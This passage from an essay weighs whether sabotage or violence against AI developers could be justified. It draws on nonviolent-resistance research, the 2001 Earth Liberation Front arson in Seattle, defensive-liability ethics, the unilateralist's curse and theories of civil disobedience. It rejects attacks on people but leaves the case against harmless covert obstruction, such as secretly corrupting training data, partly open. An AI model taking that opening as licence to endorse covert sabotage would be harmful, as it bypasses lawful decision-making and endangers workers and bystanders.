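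- **Falling success rates.** Chenoweth reported in 2020 that fewer than 34% of nonviolent revolutions had succeeded since 2010, down from about 65% in the 1990s. Violent ones did even worse, at 8%. Nonviolence has therefore become less reliable, but its relative advantage has grown from about two to one to about four to one.

Chenoweth attributed part of the decline to smaller campaigns. Average peak participation in nonviolent campaigns fell from 2.7% of the population in the 1990s to 1.3% after 2010. Chenoweth also blamed reliance on street demonstrations rather than strikes and other ways of withdrawing cooperation.

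### A fire at the University of Washington

The Earth Liberation Front (ELF) was a loose network of radical environmentalists who burned buildings and avoided killing people. Early on 21 May 2001, five people connected with it set fire to the University of Washington's Center for Urban Horticulture in Seattle. They targeted Toby Bradshaw, a scientist who was producing hybrid poplars by ordinary breeding, because they believed he was genetically engineering the trees. The fire also destroyed his colleagues' work, including endangered plants they were growing to return to the wild.

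The university rebuilt the centre for about $7 million and reopened it in early 2005. Some researchers lost several years of work or space to the fire, but nothing suggests that it slowed genetic engineering. Between 2001 and 2010, engineered varieties rose from 26% to 86% of American maize and from 68% to 93% of American soybeans.

The state responded slowly but severely. An FBI official told the Senate in 2005 that radical environmentalists and animal rights activists were the country's leading domestic terrorism threat, although they had killed nobody. Investigators used an informer to record former members of the network, and arrests began that December. One of the five arsonists killed himself in jail, and the other four received sentences of three to seven years. In 2006 Congress increased the penalties for damaging businesses that use animals. Lawful activists complained that the investigations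 scared people away from ordinary protest, though the large environmental organisations survived.

Opponents of genetically modified crops did much better in Europe. They lobbied, organised boycotts and persuaded governments, and the European Union approved no new modified crops between late 1998 and 2004. The comparison with the ELF is imperfect because some European campaigners also destroyed crops. In 1999 Greenpeace volunteers cut down a field of modified maize in England in daylight, waited for arrest and then defended their actions in court, where a jury acquitted them of criminal damage. Public opinion was largely on their side, and anyone could judge what they had done. But the European campaign won only a regional limit, and farmers in the Americas went on planting the crops.

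### How far does this apply to AI?

AI safety campaigners want a worldwide limit on a technology that several governments consider vital. None of the movements studied had quite this goal, but some of the evidence is still useful.

| Evidence | Outcome | What is similar for AI | What is different |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stephan and Chenoweth | A new government, independence or the end of an occupation | Numbers matter, and companies depend on the cooperation of their staff | Removing one government would not stop developers elsewhere |
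| Abrahms | A group's stated policy aims | Only governments can grant a treaty or a law | The known attackers had no organisation that could negotiate |
| Wasow | Votes for president | Campaigners need legislators who can win elections | AI does not yet divide the American parties as civil rights did |
| The 2021 meta-analysis | Sympathy in experiments | Many voters have no firm opinion about AI policy | Sympathy has produced few binding limits so far |

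The 53% success rate that Stephan and Chenoweth found for nonviolent campaigns is weak evidence about the chances of an AI pause. They deliberately excluded lobbying, elections and legislation, which are the main lawful routes to a limit on AI. They also left out most campaigns for social and economic reform, including the American civil rights movement. Recent nonviolent campaigns have drawn an average of 1.3% of the population, which would be about 4.4 million people in the United States, while marches about superintelligence have drawn a few hundred.

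Wasow's work and the experiments are more relevant, because a binding law in the United States would need votes and public support. They suggest that peaceful protest is more likely than violence to win both, though the effects are small and a few results suggest the opposite. Chinese public opinion may matter too, but we can't use an American voting study to predict how officials in Beijing would react to an attack.

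These studies also don't cover secret sabotage well, because voters can't react to damage they don't know about. The effect of such sabotage depends mostly on how quickly other people can replace the lost work. In the Seattle fire, for example, the arsonists targeted the wrong scientist and barely affected the industry.

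## Would sabotage be justified if the lawful routes failed?

Most critics of sabotage argue that it wouldn't slow AI and could make a treaty harder to get. It is harder to explain why the fact that sabotage is illegal should stop someone who believes that superintelligence may kill everyone, that no law will arrive in time, and that a particular act of sabotage would help.

Illegality alone is a weak objection to sabotage. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience*, most recent writers doubt that people have a general moral duty to obey the law. Even people who believe in the duty would let a driver break the speed limit to get a dying child to hospital. If trespassing were the only way to save humanity, the law against it would be a poor reason not to do it. The better objections concern the people a saboteur would harm or deceive, and whether she has the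 right to decide alone.

### The argument from defence of others

Nearly everyone except strict pacifists thinks a bystander may use force against a murderer to save his victim. The argument for sabotage extends this permission to anyone who can stop AI developers, on the grounds that the developers are endangering everyone and governments won't stop them. Philosophers usually hold that defensive force is justified only if the target is liable to it and the force is necessary, proportionate and reasonably likely to succeed.

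A person is liable to a harm if they have no right against it in the circumstances, usually because of what they have done. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) describes several rival accounts of liability. These accounts have different implications for an engineer who reasonably but mistakenly believes her work is safe.

| Account | Who is liable | The mistaken engineer |
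|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who is to blame for an unjust threat | Not liable |
| Responsibility | Someone morally responsible for an unjust threat, even without blame | Possibly liable |
| Causal | Anyone who would otherwise violate the victim's rights, even innocently | Liable if she poses the threat herself |
| Moral status | Someone who responsibly poses a threat and treats others as if they lacked rights they have | Probably not liable |

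The standard example is a careful driver who loses control of a well-maintained car and is about to hit a pedestrian. Jeff McMahan, who defends the responsibility account, thinks the pedestrian may kill the driver because the driver chose to do something she knew was risky. Others think bad luck is too weak a reason for someone to lose their right to life. Bazargan calls such people minimally responsible threateners (*Defensive Liability Without Culpability*, 2016), and his definition would cover the engineer.

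An executive who says his product might kill everyone, and builds it anyway, can't claim ignorance of the danger. But he may sincerely think he is lowering the risk, because a less careful company would otherwise build it first. A data centre's cleaners and neighbours, and the hospital patients who depend on it, are not liable on any of these accounts. Harming them would need a different justification, namely that it prevents a much greater evil.

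Most AI staff also contribute only a little to the danger. Philosophers have tested whether this matters by imagining 110 helpers who each pour a litre of water into a bath to drown someone, when 100 litres would be enough. Many people think the victim may kill one of the helpers, even though each contributes so little. But they assume that killing the helper lets the victim escape, and removing one engineer would not save anyone from superintelligence.

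The number of lives at stake helps justify an attack only if there is good evidence that it would reduce the risk of extinction rather than raise it. With about eight billion people alive, cutting that risk by one in a million would save 8,000 lives on average, which makes proportionality look like the easiest condition to meet. But an attack that raised the risk by the same amount, perhaps by discrediting a treaty, would lead to 8,000 more deaths on average, and nobody can measure effects that small.

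Alexander (2011) points out in *Self-Defense* that all self-defence comes before the act it is meant to prevent, yet almost none of the literature says how probable that act has to be. There is little doubt that a man who has raised a knife is about to attack. The probability of a disaster from superintelligence is harder to judge, because the technology does not exist yet, experts disagree widely about the danger, and any disaster would depend on many later decisions by other people.

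A saboteur might also be acting on a mistake. In one of McMahan's cases, a homeowner hears that a murderer has escaped from prison, mistakes the murderer's innocent twin for him, and takes aim. Her mistake is reasonable, but the twin has done nothing to lose his right to life, and on the responsibility account he may defend himself against her. If superintelligence turns out to be safe or far away, a saboteur with a sincere fear of it would be in the homeowner's position.

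Necessity requires a defender to compare her options, including their chances of success. Killing an attacker may be necessary if it has a 90% chance of saving the victim and breaking his arm has a 10% chance, but perhaps not if breaking his arm would work 70% of the time. Violence against AI developers fails this comparison because a single attack would barely delay the industry, and a conspiracy large enough to delay it significantly would probably be harder to organise than a treaty, since it would also have to stay secret.

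Some philosophers think a victim may fight back even with no hope of success. In one example, a man surrounded by killers can shoot one or two of them before he dies, and these philosophers justify his shots as a defence of his honour or a protest against the wrong done to him. This argument doesn't help the saboteur much, because she can protest without hurting anyone. Unlike the man's shots, which leave no one but the killers worse off, a hopeless attack on an AI company could also reduce everyone's chance of getting a lawful limit on AI development.

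Another proposed condition is that a rescuer may not act on behalf of people who validly refuse to be rescued. On one version, she must exclude the benefit to those people when judging whether the force is proportionate. Even if seven billion people refused, the benefit to the remaining billion would still count, so refusal alone might not rule out sabotage. But most people who object to sabotage doubt that there is an attack or want the medicines that AI might bring, which is different from refusing rescue. A saboteur would overrule them without hearing their reasons.

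### The unilateralist's curse

Even a careful and unselfish person can misjudge these conditions, and many people are in a position to attempt sabotage. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) explain in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that when any one of several people can do something alone, whoever thinks best of the idea effectively decides for everyone. A harmful act is then likely to happen even when nearly everyone correctly judges it to be harmful. Auctions have a similar problem, called the winner's curse. The winning bidder may have paid too much, at least in the opinion of everyone else who wanted the item, as Armstrong (2016) explains in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*.

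If each of *N* people has an independent chance *p* of wrongly judging a harmful act to be good, the chance that at least one of them acts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

If ten people each have a 5% chance of error, the chance that at least one of them errs is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. With 100 people, it is over 99%. Even if only one person in 100,000 would make the mistake, a group of 100,000 has a 63% chance of containing at least one person who would.

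Bostrom and colleagues think that people in this position should be more cautious, even if they can't talk to each other. Each should suppose that she is the most optimistic member of the group and ask what the act would be worth if that were true. In their example, someone acting alone should go ahead whenever she estimates that the act would do more good than harm. If four people could each act, each should go ahead only if her estimate of the net benefit exceeds zero by one standard deviation, roughly the typical size of an error.

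Known disagreement should make someone considering sabotage even more cautious. Suppose an act is as likely to be good as bad, and each person judges it correctly 95% of the time. If she approves of it, the odds are 19 to 1 that it is good. If one equally reliable person independently disagrees, the odds return to even, and if a second does too, there is only a 5% chance that she is right. Silence is weaker evidence than disagreement, because people may stay out of a plot for fear of prison. But the leaders of the main campaign groups, who share much of her fear about AI, have publicly rejected violence.

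These figures change if people's errors are correlated. If all ten people get their opinion from the same essay, they are right or wrong together, and the chance of at least one wrongful act falls from 40% to 5%. If their judgments are shared half the time and independent otherwise, the chance is about 23%. But when a shared error leads to action, all ten may act, so the average number of wrongful acts is the same in each case.

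Agreement is also weaker evidence when people's opinions are correlated. A commenter on *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay that criticises the 2016 paper, imagines that 90% of a population takes its opinion from one guru. Counting the people who hold the guru's view would make it look far better supported than it is. Similarly, if someone's online friends all approve of sabotage, those friends may have taken that view from a single source.

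The same reasoning counts against deciding alone to build a dangerous system. Suppose five companies could each build one, and each has an independent 20% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%. The real chance may be higher, because the model assumes that everyone acts for the common good, and companies have commercial reasons to be optimistic.

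This is a good reason to take the decision away from individual companies, but it does not entitle a saboteur to make it instead. Nobody could check her decision either, and the other four companies could carry on. Shared decisions can have the same problem. Bostrom and colleagues point out that when each member of a group can veto a good proposal, it takes only one member's misjudgment to block it. The American and Chinese vetoes in MIRI's draft treaty have this weakness.

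The main objection is that lone actors have often done good. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War although most people with the same access presumably thought he shouldn't. They admit that the world might not have been better if people had always followed their advice. Their critic adds the examples of Oskar Schindler, Harriet Tubman and Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who decided that a warning of American missiles was false. The critic thinks people are already too reluctant to defy a group.

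These cases are good arguments against conformity in general, but much weaker arguments for sabotage. Ellsberg disclosed information and stood trial, so others could judge what he had done. Schindler and Tubman rescued particular people from a danger that nobody had to predict. Petrov is the hardest case because a mistake could have been disastrous, but assessing the warning was his job.

### Lawful force and private violence

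Treaties also rely on force in the end, so their supporters can't object to all force. Yudkowsky accepts this and argues that the difference is whether people can predict and avoid the force. Lawful force, when it works properly, comes from a few known authorities whose rules an ordinary person can learn. A chief executive who doesn't build superintelligence would have nothing to fear from a ban on it. But he can't learn the rules of every stranger who might attack his home, because there is no complete list of them and each may have a different grievance.

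States can be capricious too. Some punish people under secret or retroactive laws, and others enforce clear laws only against their opponents. Predictable laws can also be terribly unjust, as Yudkowsky admits. American slave owners enforced rules that everyone understood, and an enslaved person could avoid some punishments only by submitting to slavery. Yudkowsky's distinction therefore explains why lawful force is usually less frightening, but it doesn't show that such force is justified.

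Some illegal resistance to states was legitimate, including some violence. The philosopher John Morreall defended a person who assaults a slave owner to stop him from recapturing a fugitive, in defiance of the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850. Many people admire the German officers who tried to kill Hitler in 1944. In both cases the injustice was already happening. The assault could free the fugitive, and the officers had a plan to replace the government.

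An attacker in San Francisco would be acting on a disputed forecast in a country where people can still campaign and vote, and would have no comparable way to stop the danger. The point about voting applies less to a researcher in China, who can't openly organise against the government's AI policy. But an attack there would be no more likely to stop AI development elsewhere, and the problems of liability and error would be the same.

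### Why a firm rule might be better than case-by-case judgement

Some philosophers think people should follow the rules whose general acceptance would have the best consequences, instead of judging every act separately. Bostrom and colleagues find it plausible that these rules include one against acting alone when others have equally good grounds to decide. People who believe in individual rights can also support such a rule as a guide for those who might misjudge when a right can be overridden.

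Suppose one in 100 people who feel sure their case is an exception to the rule against sabotage is correct. Allowing exceptions would then do good overall only if the one justified attack did more good than the 99 mistaken ones did harm. The true proportion is unknown, but there are reasons to expect it to be low. Frightened or angry people tend to notice evidence that supports what they already want to do. Someone planning a secret crime also can't check her reasoning with the people most likely to find a mistake in it.

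She might reply that a rule shouldn't bind the one person who is right. But the other 99 are just as sure that they are the exception, so she can't tell from her confidence whether she is.

A rule that people must always obey the law would be too broad, because it would have condemned those who sheltered fugitives. A better rule would forbid people to harm others secretly or violently on the basis of a forecast that well-informed people dispute. It would still allow rescue, disclosure and refusal to work. Its purpose is to restrict private judgement where errors are hardest to detect or reverse. That purpose is independent of the conclusion about sabotage, although a critic could say the rule was tailored to fit it.

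### Open law-breaking, covert obstruction and violence

In John Rawls's account of civil disobedience, which is the most influential, people who break the law openly and accept the penalty show that they still respect the legal system. Crooked Timber's *a superb new book on the duty of resistance* (2018) points out that this account assumes a nearly just society.

Rawls allowed civil disobedience only against serious and long-standing injustice, as a last resort, and in coordination with other minorities that have similar grievances. He wanted the injustice to be clear from principles that nearly everyone shares. Warnings about superintelligence don't fit that requirement well, because people disagree about whether the danger exists. Ronald Dworkin similarly rejected civil disobedience against nuclear weapons because it depended on a judgement about policy. Robert Goodin replied that the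 line between justice and policy is arbitrary.

Goodin has the better argument. Exposing people to a risk of death without their consent is a matter of justice, even if experts disagree about the size of the risk. A short, peaceful blockade also does little damage if the protesters are wrong, so they should need less certainty than Rawls required.

The philosopher Candice Delmas thinks people may sometimes resist injustice through uncivil disobedience, and may even have a duty to. She uses the term for principled law-breaking that is covert, evasive, violent or offensive. *Uncivil Disobedience* begins with examples such as the suffragettes who smashed shop windows and cut telegraph wires, and the Russian band Pussy Riot, who staged a protest in a Moscow cathedral. The term covers acts as different as graffiti and riots, so each needs its own assessment, and citing her work as a general defence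 of sabotage would be a mistake.

| | Open law-breaking | Covert obstruction | Violence against people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Sitting in an office doorway until arrested | Secretly corrupting training data | Firebombing a home |
| Rawls's category | Civil disobedience | Outside civil disobedience | Outside civil disobedience |
| Delmas's category | Civil | Uncivil | Uncivil |
| Can others check the decision? | Yes, at once | Only after discovery | Only after the harm |
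| What it would take to justify it | A serious grievance and little harm to others | Also a strong reason for secrecy, and confidence that nobody will be hurt | A liable target, necessity, proportionality and a reasonable chance of success |

Some acts of sabotage are much worse than others. An engineer who secretly corrupts data wrongs her colleagues, but much less than an arsonist wrongs a family by setting fire to their house with them inside. Covert obstruction can still be dangerous. For example, activists who drive metal spikes into trees to prevent logging can injure sawmill workers.

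Some philosophers count all property damage as violence, while others think minor damage can be nonviolent if it relates clearly to the protest's message, as when pacifists hammer the nose cones of warheads. Smashing a lock in public and waiting for the police is closer to a blockade than to arson. Burning an occupied building is violence even if the arsonist only wanted to destroy the computers.

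### When has the law failed?

Rawls thought protesters could claim to have reached a last resort once earlier appeals had shown that the majority was immovable or apathetic. He didn't require them to exhaust legal methods, since they could always repeat the ones that had failed. The majority doesn't seem apathetic about AI. Voters are worried, and Congress has a bill to ban superintelligence, though the bill has nowhere near enough votes to pass over a veto.

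Whether the lawful routes have failed depends largely on how soon superintelligence will arrive. Someone who expects it by the end of 2027 can point out that even the Montreal Protocol took 15 years from the first warning to its entry into force, while someone who expects it in 2050 sees a young movement quickly gaining support. Asking whether sabotage is a last resort therefore can't settle the argument, because people on each side will answer using the forecast they already believe.

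Institutions that move slowly have not failed as long as officials still respond to evidence and opponents can still replace them. People who expect disaster before those institutions act have reason to escalate to strikes or civil disobedience. But even if they are right about the timing, the failure of every lawful route would not make sabotage effective or make its victims morally liable to be harmed.

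Critics of sabotage also disagree about whether their case rests on principle or on likely effects. Most of the practical objections would disappear if a device could secretly stop all frontier training for ten years without injuring anyone. But the person who used it would still be deciding for eight billion people and could be wrong, and some of them might die for lack of a medicine that AI would have produced. A critic who cares only about effects might approve if the risk of extinction were high enough. One who thinks nobody may make such a decision alone would object, and would have to object equally to a company that builds superintelligence without the world's consent.

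No saboteur has such a device. Both kinds of reason count against attacks on people, and on the present evidence either would be enough to reject them. The case against covert obstruction that endangered nobody would depend more on its effects and the risk of misjudgement, so people who think the danger from AI is near and certain will find that case less convincing.
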